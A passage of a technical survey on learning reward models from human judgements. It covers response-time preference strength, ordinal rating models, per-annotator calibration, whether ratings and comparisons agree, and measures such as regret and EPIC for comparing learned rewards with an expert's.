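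Besides labels, Kaufmann and colleagues use response time as a sign of preference strength, because people tend to answer faster when they feel a larger difference. In the drift-diffusion model, the standard psychological account, a person gathers noisy evidence until it crosses a threshold, which happens sooner when the difference is large. But response time also depends on reading speed and text length, so three seconds may be quick for one person and slow for another.

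Suppose a group has $k$ comparisons, sorted from strongest to weakest, and let $s_i$ be the winner's predicted reward minus the loser's in comparison $i$. Kaufmann and colleagues put an imaginary item with a fixed strength of zero at the bottom of the list. The loss is then

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \frac{e^{s_i}}{1 + \sum_{j=i}^{k} e^{s_j}}.$$

This is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. It picks the strongest comparison first, then the strongest of the rest, and so on. The 1 in the denominator is the imaginary item, and it pushes every $s_i$ above zero, so that winners get higher rewards than losers. A group of one leaves

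$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{s_1}}{1 + e^{s_1}} = \ln\!\left(1 + e^{-s_1}\right),$$

which is the Bradley-Terry loss. Comparisons with no sign of strength can therefore go into the same dataset as groups of one.

Suppose the model predicts gaps of 2 and 1 for two comparisons by one annotator. If the annotator answered the first faster, the loss is 0.72. If the annotator answered the second faster, the loss is 1.53, and training pushes the two gaps towards the opposite order. Tripling both response times would not change the loss, because it depends only on which answer was faster. The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.44 in either case.

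### Results with simulated and real annotators

Kaufmann and colleagues first simulated 50 comparisons at a time in five groups, with response times that depended on the reward gap plus noise. In one version each group had its own speed, and in the other all groups were equally fast. The table shows how often the learned reward predicted new choices:

| Method | Groups differ in speed | Groups equally fast |
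|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, ignoring time | 76.9% | 76.0% |
| Regression on raw times | 64.8% | 81.8% |
| Ranking across all groups | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| Ranking within each group | 80.8% | 80.7% |

The regression used the exact formula linking reward gaps to average times, except for each group's speed. It did best when everyone was equally fast. When speeds differed, it did worst, and ranking across groups also did worse than ignoring time. Ranking within groups reduced performance very little when the groups were unnecessary. Across three ways of simulating people, ranking within groups matched Bradley-Terry with 61% to 83% of the data.

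The results with real annotators are much less clear. Kaufmann and colleagues trained language-model reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses, and tested them on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2:

| Sign of strength | Score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |
| Stated strength, "clear" or "slight" | 53.2 |
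| Random order | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |

Ordering by response time was no better than ordering at random, even within groups that had the same annotator and similar text lengths. The recorded time also covered other tasks, such as grading separate qualities and writing justifications, so it may be a poor measure of how long the choice took. A dataset that timed only the choice would be a fairer test.

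Stated strength, the case closest to the slider and the video labels, gained 0.6 points over Bradley-Terry, which is not statistically significant. With two labels, most rankings contained only two comparisons. A third of the comparisons had no partner with a different label, so that third added nothing beyond Bradley-Terry.

Agreement among annotators worked best, but it doesn't measure how strongly any one person prefers an option. It is high when four people want the same thing, even if none of them cares much. It also counts every "clear" preference as 1 and every "slight" one as 0.5, whoever gave it, so it assumes a shared rating scale, which ranking within annotators avoids. Kaufmann and colleagues report that it matched Bradley-Terry with about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair needs four annotators instead of one, so it still takes almost three times as many judgements.

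### Which uses survive a personal scale

A shared margin is safe only if everyone's grades rise at the same rate with the reward gap, and the three annotators who judged the same 750 videos show that this assumption can be badly wrong. A margin with a separate scale for each person, such as $\kappa$ for the slider or $\sigma$ in the Beta model, can still work, but only if each person gives enough answers to estimate their scale and the curve has the assumed shape.

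The order of one person's grades is still meaningful under far weaker assumptions. Apart from noise, the grade only has to rise with the latent reward gap, whatever the shape of the curve. Labels that merge, as A5's nearly did, lose some of the order but don't reverse it.

Even this assumption can fail if people grade their preferences by subtracting ratings on a curved scale. Handover 3 is better than handover 2 by 0.4, and handover 5 is better than handover 4 by 0.2. On Cara's scale, those gaps are 4.8 and 5.4, so she would call the smaller improvement the stronger preference. Ranking her comparisons separately from everyone else's would not correct this, because she would put her own comparisons in the wrong order.

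## Estimating each annotator's rating scale

Ratings can show that two handovers were both bad, which a comparison between them can't. Using ratings from several people requires estimating each person's rating scale together with the latent rewards, because fitting a single model to everyone's raw numbers confuses differences in scale with noise or differences in behaviour. The most flexible methods learn each person's cut-off for every rating category, and the simplest learn one number for how severely each person rates.

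### Cut-offs between categories

In the same year as their model for comparisons, Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Gaussian Processes for Ordinal Regression*, published one for ratings. It treats a rating as one of several ordered categories and assumes nothing about the distances between them. The person forms an impression, equal to the latent reward plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports category $k$ if the impression falls between two thresholds, $b_{k-1}$ and $b_k$. Hence

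$$P(s = k) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b_k - r}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{b_{k-1} - r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where the lowest threshold is $-\infty$ and the highest is $+\infty$. The latent reward has the usual Gaussian process prior, and Chu and Ghahramani fit the model with either the Laplace approximation or expectation propagation.

Suppose handover 3 has a latent reward of 0.6 and the noise is 0.2. A lenient annotator who calls a handover bad if their impression is below 0.3 and good if it is above 0.7 will call handover 3 good 31% of the time and bad 7%. A severe annotator with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 will call it good 7% of the time and bad 31%. If the model has separate thresholds for each annotator, a "good" from the lenient one and a "bad" from the severe one can support the same latent reward.

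The thresholds needn't be evenly spaced, so they can follow a curved scale. If Cara rounded her ratings to whole numbers, the thresholds on either side of 61 would be at latent rewards of 0.18 and 0.32, and those on either side of 74 at 0.95 and 0.98. A model that learned these thresholds would correct for the curve in her ratings. As with comparisons, it could learn them only by assuming that the noise is equally large everywhere.

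Separate thresholds take a lot of data. On a ten-point scale, 100 annotators have 900 thresholds between them, and someone who never gives a 2 provides little information about where theirs lie. The *many-facet Rasch model*, which *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends for scoring language models, needs only 109 numbers for the same people. Everyone shares nine thresholds, and each annotator $j$ has a severity $\alpha_j$ that moves all nine by the same amount:

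$$\ln \frac{P(s = k)}{P(s = k-1)} = r - \alpha_j - b_k.$$

This corrects for a strict judge, but not for one who avoids both ends of the scale. (*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) learns thresholds for graded comparisons.)

*Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2013) fixes everyone's thresholds halfway between whole numbers and gives each annotator only a precision and a probability of answering at random. Lakshminarayanan and Teh point out that learning separate thresholds would make the latent values unidentifiable. The rewards would again have no fixed zero or unit, because the thresholds could shift and stretch with them. Fixing two of one annotator's thresholds removes this ambiguity, provided something links the other annotators' ratings to that person's.

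If the model fixes everyone's thresholds, an annotator who is perfectly consistent but always one category too severe looks inaccurate, so the model gives that person's ratings less weight instead of correcting them. Rogers and colleagues had earlier used a Gaussian process prior to combine ratings from several raters in *Semi-parametric analysis of multi-rater data*, so that the ratings of one text help to predict those of similar texts.

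### Rating-based reinforcement learning

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network on labels such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". The network predicts a return for each clip. White and colleagues rescale these returns so that the lowest among the rated clips is 0 and the highest is 1, and then choose class boundaries $B_0 = 0, B_1, \dots, B_n = 1$. For a clip with rescaled return $G$, the probability of class $k$ is proportional to

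$$\exp\!\big(-h\,(G - B_k)(G - B_{k+1})\big).$$

The exponent is positive only if $G$ lies between the class's boundaries, and it is highest halfway between them. The constant $h$ sets how sharply the probabilities change. Training minimises the negative log-probability of the label the person gave.

White and colleagues fit the boundaries to each person's scale by placing them so that the predicted classes have the same proportions as that person's labels. The five handovers in the example have rescaled returns of 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If one person called one handover bad, one neutral and three good, the boundaries are at 0.1 and 0.4. If another person called three bad, one neutral and one good, they are at 0.7 and 0.9. With $h = 30$, handover 3 has a probability above 99% of being "good" for the first person and a 93% probability of being "bad" for the second.

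In a study with 20 people, each spent 30 minutes rating clips of a simulated robot and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips. Policies learned from ratings did about as well as those learned from comparisons, or better. People gave 14.03 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and found rating less demanding. Shah and colleagues found comparing faster in every task, but the two results may not conflict, because each comparison here meant watching two clips, so people got through 17.4 clips a minute when comparing. The ratings also had only two classes, good and bad, so each rating was no more informative than a comparison, and people could differ on only one threshold.

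One of the paper's authors rated a running robot using different numbers of classes, and three to seven worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that people lose track of what each class means when there are too many.

Later methods change the loss. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) adds a regression on the ratings, arguing that the original loss ignores the order of the classes. This is only partly right, because the class boundaries are ordered, even though the loss depends only on the probability of the chosen class. The regression treats the labels as evenly spaced numbers, which makes the reward depend on the annotator's rating scale again.

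In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) use no boundaries between classes. At each training step they draw one trajectory from each class, rank the predicted returns, and penalise the mean squared difference between rank and class. If the classes are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1 + 0 + 1)/3$, or 0.67. In practice they smooth the ranks slightly so that the network can learn from them. White and colleagues' loss pulls every clip in a class towards the middle of that class, which can rule out the person's true reward function. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the ratings contain no errors, their own loss is lowest for exactly those reward functions that give every trajectory in a higher class a higher return than every trajectory in a lower one. Like error-free comparisons, the ratings then show which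 returns are higher but not by how much.

They tested this with eight people, who each chose how many classes to use. Their choices ranged from 4 to 12. The new loss led to faster learning and higher returns than White and colleagues' in both tasks. However, each reward model learned from one participant's ratings, so the participants' scales didn't have to match. Ranking within each annotator's ratings would be an obvious way to extend the method to a group, as *ResponseRank* does for strengths of preference.

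### Ratings and comparisons in one objective

People can also give both kinds of judgement. For the bottle robot, Kupcsik and colleagues fitted the latent rewards of all the handovers by minimising

$$J(\mathbf{r}) = -\sum_k \ln \Phi(z_k) + \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\sum_i (s_i - r_i)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{r}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{r}.$$

The first term, with $z_k$ as before, covers the comparisons, the second covers the ratings from 1 to 10, and the third is the Gaussian process prior. (The printed formula omits the factor of 1/2 in the last term, which would double the prior's weight.) The model reduces to Chu and Ghahramani's model for comparisons when there are no ratings, and to ordinary Gaussian process regression when there are no comparisons. The rating term is convex, so the whole objective still has a single minimum.

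The robot's rise from 6.8 to about 8 points is an average over five learning trials from scratch. The arm learned to turn more easily with the person's hand, as its rotational stiffness fell from 2.75 to 1.29 newton-metres per radian. It also learned to adapt to the hand's speed. For a hand moving at one metre per second, it cut the vertical stiffness by 281 newtons per metre, which reduced the force on the person. The reward is the reward model's own estimate for the latest handovers, so its rise is weaker evidence than it looks. Kupcsik and colleagues also report shorter handovers with smaller forces and jerks, but illustrate this with a few typical cases.

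The term $(s_i - r_i)^2$ is a problem when there are several people, because it assumes they all rate on the same scale as the latent reward. Suppose a severe person rates handover A as 6, a generous one rates handover B as 7, and someone who saw both prefers A. With both noise scales at 1 and the prior left out, the fitted rewards are 6.54 for A and 6.46 for B. A is barely ahead because the model treats the difference in scale as two rating errors.

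### A slope and an offset for each person

The remedy is to give each annotator a line. If $s_{ij}$ is annotator $j$'s rating of handover $i$, the middle term becomes

$$\sum_{i,j} \left[\frac{(s_{ij} - a_j r_i - b_j)^2}{2\tau_j^2} + \ln \tau_j\right],$$

where the logarithm stops the model from explaining everything as noise. The term for comparisons stays the same. The objective is no longer convex, since it multiplies the unknown $a_j$ by the unknown $r_i$, so the computer has to alternate between fitting the rewards and fitting the lines.

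With a slope and an offset for each annotator, the latent reward again has no fixed zero or unit. Replacing every $r_i$ by $c\,r_i + d$, every $a_j$ by $a_j/c$ and every $b_j$ by $b_j - a_j d/c$ leaves the predicted ratings unchanged. The comparisons don't change either if their noise scale is also multiplied by $c$. Two numbers therefore have to be fixed. One option is to set $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ for a reference annotator. If that is Ana, the latent reward is in her points, and Ben's line has a slope of 2.14 and an offset of 55.7, which correctly converts her 6.2 for handover 3 to his 69. Another option is to fix the prior's mean at 0 and its amplitude at 1. In either case the slopes have to be positive, and a line can't straighten Cara's scale.

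### Harsh raters and worse items

Suppose one rater's average is 4 and another's is 7. The first may be harsher, or may have seen worse handovers. If they rated no handover in common and nothing else connects their handovers, we can't tell which from the ratings. Making the first rater harsher fits the data just as well as lowering the latent reward of everything that rater saw.

One shared handover can separate the two explanations if all raters have the same slope. If the raters give it 5 and 7, the first is 2 points harsher, and the remaining 1 point of the gap comes from worse handovers. With rating noise of 1 point, the estimated difference in harshness has a typical error of about 1.4 points with one shared handover and about 0.3 with 20. If slopes can also differ, the raters need at least two shared handovers of clearly different quality. If one rater scores them 3 and 5 and the other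 scores them 4 and 8, the second rater's numbers are twice the first's, minus 2. Estimating separate thresholds requires shared handovers near each threshold.

Two raters can be linked through others, so not every pair has to rate the same handovers. If Ana shares handovers with Ben, and Ben shares others with Cara, then Ana and Cara are linked, although errors accumulate along the chain. Giving everyone the same small set of handovers avoids this. Comparisons between handovers that different people rated can also link raters, as can a Gaussian process if the handovers are similar enough. If handovers are assigned at random, their average quality is the same for every rater in the long run, so a lasting gap between raters' average ratings reflects a difference in harshness.

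### Calibrating a finished reward model

A trained reward model can serve as the link too. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, whose title stands for "per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage", fits each rater's line to the scores of a reward model and leaves the model itself unchanged. The main data come from PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries talked to language models and rated the replies from 0 to 100. The method has four steps:

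1. Train one reward model on everybody's comparisons.
2. For each rater, fit a line from the model's scores to that person's ratings. Record the slope, the offset and the sampling variance $V$ of each, which shrinks as the number of ratings grows.
3. Estimate how much slopes truly vary between people, by subtracting the average $V$ from the variance of the fitted slopes. Do the same for offsets. If the result is negative, use zero.
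4. Move each rater's slope and offset towards the population average.

The last step uses the weight

$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}, \qquad \text{estimate} = \omega \times \text{own} + (1 - \omega) \times \text{population},$$

where $\tau^2$ now stands for the true variance between people, not the noise in a rating. In PRISM, $\tau^2$ is 115.7 for the offsets. The ratings scatter around the population line with a standard deviation of 23.5, so $V$ for an offset is $23.5^2$ divided by the number of ratings. Suppose a rater's own offset is 40 and the population's is 60 (both invented):

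| Number of ratings | $V$ | $\omega$ | Offset used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92.0 | 0.56 | 48.9 |
| 24 | 23.0 | 0.83 | 43.3 |
| 144 | 3.8 | 0.97 | 40.6 |

The number of ratings per person in the data ranges from 6 to 144. Slopes are harder to estimate. For the people with the fewest ratings, $V$ is about four times $\tau^2$, so their own slope estimates get a weight of only 0.2.

Raj tested the method on held-out ratings from 1,394 people. The root-mean-square error was 25.52 points with one shared line, 23.73 with separate lines and 23.33 with shrunk lines. Most of the improvement comes from giving people their own lines, and shrinkage reduces the error by another 0.4 points. Shrinkage matters most for people with few ratings. Separate lines need about 20 ratings per person to match the shared line, while shrunk lines do better than it from five ratings onwards. At around three ratings,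 even shrunk lines do worse than the shared line, so Raj advises using the shared line until a person has given five.

### Why pair accuracy stayed the same

The share of pairs in which the model picked the response that the rater preferred was 0.683 with both the shared line and the shrunk lines. Changing a rater's line doesn't affect this share as long as the slope is positive, because a higher score always becomes a higher predicted rating. For example, scores of 1 and 2 become 58 and 66 on a line with slope 8 and offset 50, and 23 and 26 on a line with slope 3 and offset 20, so the second response gets the higher predicted rating on both lines. One of the 1,394 shrunk slopes was slightly negative, but this didn't affect the result.

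Calibration thus can't correct a reward model that ranks responses wrongly, but it can improve losses that depend on the size of the gap between two scores. In the Bradley-Terry loss, a rater's offset cancels and the slope acts like a precision. Raj reports an average improvement of 5.7% in this loss, but the median change was near zero, so a minority of pairs account for the gain.

### How much of this is a rating scale?

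Most of the gain on PRISM doesn't depend on the reward model. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, and adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%, compared with 8.58% for the full method. Adjusting the offsets helps even when the model's scores are shuffled at random, since knowing that someone usually gives 40 is useful for predicting their next rating, whatever the response.

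The offset also depends on which responses a person rated, not only on how harsh they are. Raj centres the model's scores on each rater's own average, so the fitted offset is that person's average rating. If a rater of ordinary harshness happens to see worse responses than usual, their average might be 10 points below the population's. With six ratings, shrinkage raises their offset by 4.4 points, although nothing was wrong with it. PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, is a cleaner test. Its 100 annotators and 150 prompts yielded 15,000 ratings, so apparently everyone rated every prompt, and differences between their averages come from the annotators themselves. The error fell by 9.66% there, but oddly, adjusting only the slopes or only the offsets made predictions worse.

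Slopes are similarly ambiguous, since a shallow slope can mean either a narrow scale or disagreement with the majority. An annotator who uses the whole scale from 0 to 100 but has different tastes will have a nearly flat line, because the shared model's scores barely predict their ratings. Raj finds that differences in values account for most of the variation in slopes on PRISM. Multiplying the shared reward by a smaller number is the right correction only when the scale is narrow.

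The method failed badly with some base models, increasing the error by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. However, these tests used five qualities of a response, such as coherence and verbosity, as raters instead of individual people. The two models' coherence scores hardly varied, which may be why the fitted lines were poor, though Raj doesn't claim to have shown the cause. With real raters, results improved for all six combinations of three base models and two datasets.

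Shrinkage made predictions worse for 28% of raters. It adjusts estimates most for people with few ratings, including those whose scales really are unusual. Engineers also can't replace individual calibration with calibration by demographic group. Among six traits, only gender was statistically reliably related to either the slope or the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets.

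### Do ratings and comparisons agree?

Combining ratings and comparisons in one objective assumes that both reflect a single latent reward. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this assumption with responses from a small language model. Annotators rated single responses from 1 to 7, and separately chose the better response in a pair or called the two equal. Comparisons derived from the ratings matched the direct comparisons for only 40.6% of 500 pairs. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, they matched for 42% of about 42,000 pairs.

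| Outcome | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Tie both times | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Same winner both times | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| A tie one time, a winner the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreement involves ties, and many of these are harmless. Two responses with different latent rewards can both get a 6 if they fall between the same two thresholds. This could explain the 27.5% of pairs in which people gave equal ratings but chose a winner. Opposite winners are a more serious conflict. When ratings and comparisons both produced a winner, they agreed in 66% of cases for people and 62% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, where guessing would give about 50%.

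Bansal and colleagues collected the two kinds of human judgement independently, so some of the reversals may be disagreements between people. That can't explain the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which made both kinds of judgement itself. Noise is a likely cause, since the inconsistent pairs were closer in quality than the consistent ones. Ratings may well be noisier than comparisons, since Zhao and colleagues' 15 experts agreed less when rating paintings than when comparing them.

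But the annotators' explanations suggest that asking people to rate responses rather than compare them also changes what they look for. In one case, annotators who compared two responses chose the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated the responses marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions.

The difference also affects the evaluation of trained models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. They measured how often people preferred the chosen response to a reference model's. When people compared the responses directly, the model trained on comparisons raised this win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were about 4 and 5 points, respectively.

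A slope and an offset can't reconcile judgments that pick opposite winners, because an increasing line preserves order. To tell whether noise or a change of criteria causes these reversals, the same people would have to judge the same pairs both ways more than once. The reversals would vary between rounds if they came from noise and recur if they came from a change of criteria.

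## Comparing learned returns with an expert's returns

After fitting a reward model, an engineer still has to check whether it agrees with the expert. Learned returns have their own zero and unit, so their values can differ greatly from the expert's even if the model is excellent. The comparison also depends on whether "the expert's returns" means ratings, the output of a formula, or the returns of demonstrations.

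### Ratings, formulas and demonstrations

Comparing the learned returns with a person's ratings of whole runs tests whether the model predicts that person's judgements. The ratings also depend on the person's rating scale and errors, and they don't show which steps the person liked.

If an expert has written a reward function, a computer can compute the exact return of any run, including runs nobody has watched. Bewley and colleagues used such functions for their flying tasks. Comparing learned returns with these exact returns tests whether a method can recover a known reward, but not whether real people's answers would match those computed from the function.

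If the expert demonstrates the task, a good learned reward should score the demonstrations above clumsy attempts. Many bad rewards also pass this test, because a model can learn to reward anything that resembles the demonstrations. People may also want a robot to behave differently from how they do. Bıyık and colleagues cite research in which people preferred autonomous cars to drive more timidly than they did themselves.

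(Daniel and colleagues used none of these for their robot hand, and instead labelled what had happened to the box in each grasp.)

### Five handovers

Suppose an expert assigns returns of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 to five handovers, and a model assigns them −1.1, −0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.1. The root-mean-square error between the two lists is 5.66. By this measure, the model does worse than predicting the expert's average of 5.4 every time, which would give an error of only 2.42.

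Most of the error comes from the difference in scale. The line that best converts learned returns into the expert's points is

$$\text{expert's return} \approx 3.25 \times \text{learned return} + 5.4.$$

It predicts 1.8, 4.1, 5.7, 6.4 and 9.0, and the error falls to 0.44. This error is still in the expert's points, so it would be ten times larger if the expert had used a scale ten times as wide. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the expert's returns, 2.42, gives a unitless ratio of 0.18. This ratio equals $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the *Pearson correlation*, here 0.98.

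The *Spearman correlation* is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. It is 1 here because both lists have the same order. Kendall's tau is also 1, and pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model picks the handover with the higher expert return, is 100%. Without ties, tau is twice the pair accuracy minus one, so a model that orders 68% of pairs correctly has a tau of 0.36.

Log-likelihood measures how much probability the model gave to the expert's choices. The table uses the Bradley-Terry formula with a noise scale of 1, and assumes that the expert always chooses the handover with the higher return. It also shows what happens to each measure if the learned returns change:

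| Measure | Original | Doubled, plus 3 | Last return raised to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 5.66 | 2.60 | 4.45 |
| Error after fitting a line | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1.40 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Spearman correlation and Kendall's tau | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pair accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average log-likelihood of choices | −0.34 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

Pearson correlation and the error after fitting a line don't depend on the zero or unit of the learned returns. Spearman correlation, Kendall's tau and pair accuracy depend only on the order of the returns. Log-likelihood depends on the unit but not the zero, because the unit determines how confident the predictions are. Doubling the returns improves the log-likelihood here only because the expert makes no mistakes. If the expert had once chosen the worst handover over the best, doubling would have lowered the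 average log-likelihood from −0.56 to −0.62.

The last column shows why order alone isn't enough. With the model's original returns, a certain handover 4 correctly scores higher than an even chance of handover 1 or 5. After the change, the gamble scores higher, yet the rank measures stay perfect, and the raw error and log-likelihood even improve.

### Making the comparison fair

The slope of the fitted line has to be positive. If all five learned returns had the opposite sign, the model would rank the handovers backwards, but a line with a slope of −3.25 would still give an error of 0.44. If the slope can't go below zero, the best line is flat and the error is 2.42.

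Each expert needs a separate fitted line. Suppose a model perfectly predicts the latent rewards of Ana and Ben's handovers. Its correlation is 1 with each person's ratings but only 0.13 with their pooled ratings, because most of the variation in the pooled ratings comes from the difference between their scales. Shrinkage of the kind Raj uses makes the lines more reliable for experts with few ratings.

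The engineer should test on runs not used to train the model or fit the line. A line through two runs always fits perfectly, and even with five handovers, the error of 0.44 understates the error to expect on new ones. Fitting the line to four handovers, predicting the fifth, and repeating this for each handover gives an error of 0.59.

The runs should also vary, but one extreme run can dominate a Pearson correlation. Suppose the robot drops one bottle and delivers four. The expert's returns are 0, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and the model's are 0, 10, 9, 8 and 7. The Pearson correlation is 0.84, although the model ranks all the successful handovers backwards. The Spearman correlation is 0 and the pair accuracy is 40%. Using only similar runs can lower the Pearson correlation. The middle three handovers of the original five have a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.98 for all five, because their returns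 are closer together.

Finally, an expert's inconsistency limits how well any model can do. Suppose each rating is a steady judgement plus independent noise, and two rounds of ratings of the same runs have a correlation of $\rho_{\text{repeat}}$. This correlation is the share of the variance that comes from the steady judgement, so a model that knew the steady judgement exactly would have a correlation of

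$$\rho_{\text{max}} = \sqrt{\rho_{\text{repeat}}}$$

with a single round. If the rounds correlate at 0.81, the ceiling is 0.90. A model can therefore agree with an expert's ratings better than the expert does. Averaging the two rounds raises the ceiling to 0.95.

Accuracy on comparisons has a similar ceiling. An expert who picks the better run 90% of the time, with independent errors, gives the same answer to a repeated comparison 82% of the time, because $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. A perfect model would match 90% of the expert's answers, so a model that matches 85% has little room to improve. If the expert remembers the first answer and repeats it, the errors aren't independent and the estimated ceiling is too high.

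### Regret, and how a small error can hide it

Engineers fit reward models to train policies, so it matters most how well the trained policy does by the expert's reward. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under that reward, $\pi^*$ the best policy, and $\hat\pi$ the best policy according to the learned reward. The *regret* is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi).$$

Taking this difference cancels the zero point of the expert's scale, and dividing it by the gap between the best and worst policies' returns also removes the scale's unit. Knox and colleagues proposed that people choosing between clips compare a similar shortfall, measured for each clip.

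A model can have a tiny average error and still cause a large regret. Suppose the robot throws the bottle in one of every 1,000 test runs. The expert assigns a return of −10 to a throw and 9 to the best handovers. The model assigns 10 to a throw and matches the expert on everything else. Its average absolute error is $20/1000 = 0.02$, and it orders about 99.8% of random pairs correctly. But a policy trained on its returns throws the bottle every time, for a regret of 19.

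This requires that throws are rare in the data, that the model overrates them, and that the policy can produce them whenever it likes. A short calculation shows how much the data have to cover. Put the learned returns on the expert's scale, and let $\epsilon$ be their average absolute error on the data. Suppose that neither $\pi^*$ nor $\hat\pi$ produces any run more than $K$ times as often as it occurs in the data. The learned reward then misjudges the expected return of each policy by at most $K\epsilon$. Since $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi^*$ by the learned reward,

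$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 2K\epsilon.$$

In the example, $K$ is at least 1,000, so the bound is at least 40, which makes it almost useless. An engineer can reduce $K$ by keeping the policy close to the data, or can collect new judgements as the policy changes, as Kupcsik and colleagues did with the bottle robot.

Fluri and colleagues (2024) warn that a reward model with low training error can still produce a policy with high regret (*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*). In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue that low error on a test set doesn't guarantee low regret either, because optimising a reward changes which behaviour occurs. Training a policy and measuring its regret directly avoids this problem, but it takes a lot of computation, and a bad result may be caused by the training algorithm instead of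 the reward.

### EPIC: comparing rewards without training a policy

An engineer who has a formula for the expert's reward can compare the two reward functions directly. Correlating their returns is the simplest method, but it fails if runs start in different situations. Suppose handovers 2 and 5 were to a seated person, and the model scores every such handover 3 points lower. The robot can't choose whether the person sits, so this affects none of its decisions, but the correlation in the five-handover example drops from 0.98 to 0.13. Potential shaping, described earlier, causes this kind of shift.

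Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, therefore compare the rewards of single steps, after removing any shaping. Their method is called *EPIC*, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. For a step from state $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, it replaces the reward $R$ with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

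where $A$ is a random action and $S$ and $S'$ are independent random states from the same distribution. Suppose shaping has added $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, and let $m$ be the average of $\Phi$ over the random states. The four terms then change by

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s), \quad \gamma^2 m - \gamma\Phi(s'), \quad \Phi(s) - \gamma m, \quad \gamma m - \gamma^2 m,$$

which add up to zero. EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of steps, and turns it into a distance:

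$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The EPIC distance between two rewards is 0 if they differ only by shaping, a positive scale factor and a constant added to every step, and 1 if they are exact opposites. In a simulated task where a point mass starts at random positions on a line, EPIC gave two equivalent rewards a distance below 0.001, while the distance based on the correlation of returns was 0.56.

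EPIC can also detect differences that a trained policy doesn't show. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards for a small grid with a cliff. The rewards lead to the same best route if every move succeeds, but to different routes if the agent sometimes slips. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, so an engineer who had tested only on the grid without slipping would still have a warning that they differ.

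They prove that, with a finite number of states and actions,

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D,$$

where $R$ is the expert's reward and $\lVert R \rVert_2$ measures its typical size. As in the calculation above, $K$ limits how much more often the two best policies make a step than it occurs in the chosen set.

They then learned rewards for a maze in which the agent has to get round a wall. A program with access to the true reward supplied the training data. The table gives the EPIC distance from the true reward, measured on steps from random actions, from an expert policy and from a mixture of both. The last two columns give the true return of a policy trained on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved:

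| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return, original | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on true rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

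Policies trained on the reward learned from comparisons did about as well as those trained on the reward learned by regression, even though the comparisons didn't include the program's numbers. A new policy trained on the reward learned from demonstrations did badly, although the policy originally trained alongside that reward had reached a return of −5.4. Successfully copying an expert therefore doesn't show that the learned reward is right.

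Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage, a maze version of the bottle-throwing example, to make the measures give misleading results. It equals the true reward except near one spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random actions rarely reach that spot and the expert never goes there, so only the mixture exposes the problem.

### STARC and the environment

EPIC considers all combinations of states and actions, including impossible ones. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this evaluates a learned reward on transitions unlike any in its training data, where its values are inaccurate. The paper proposes DARD, a distance that removes shaping using the environment's actual transitions.

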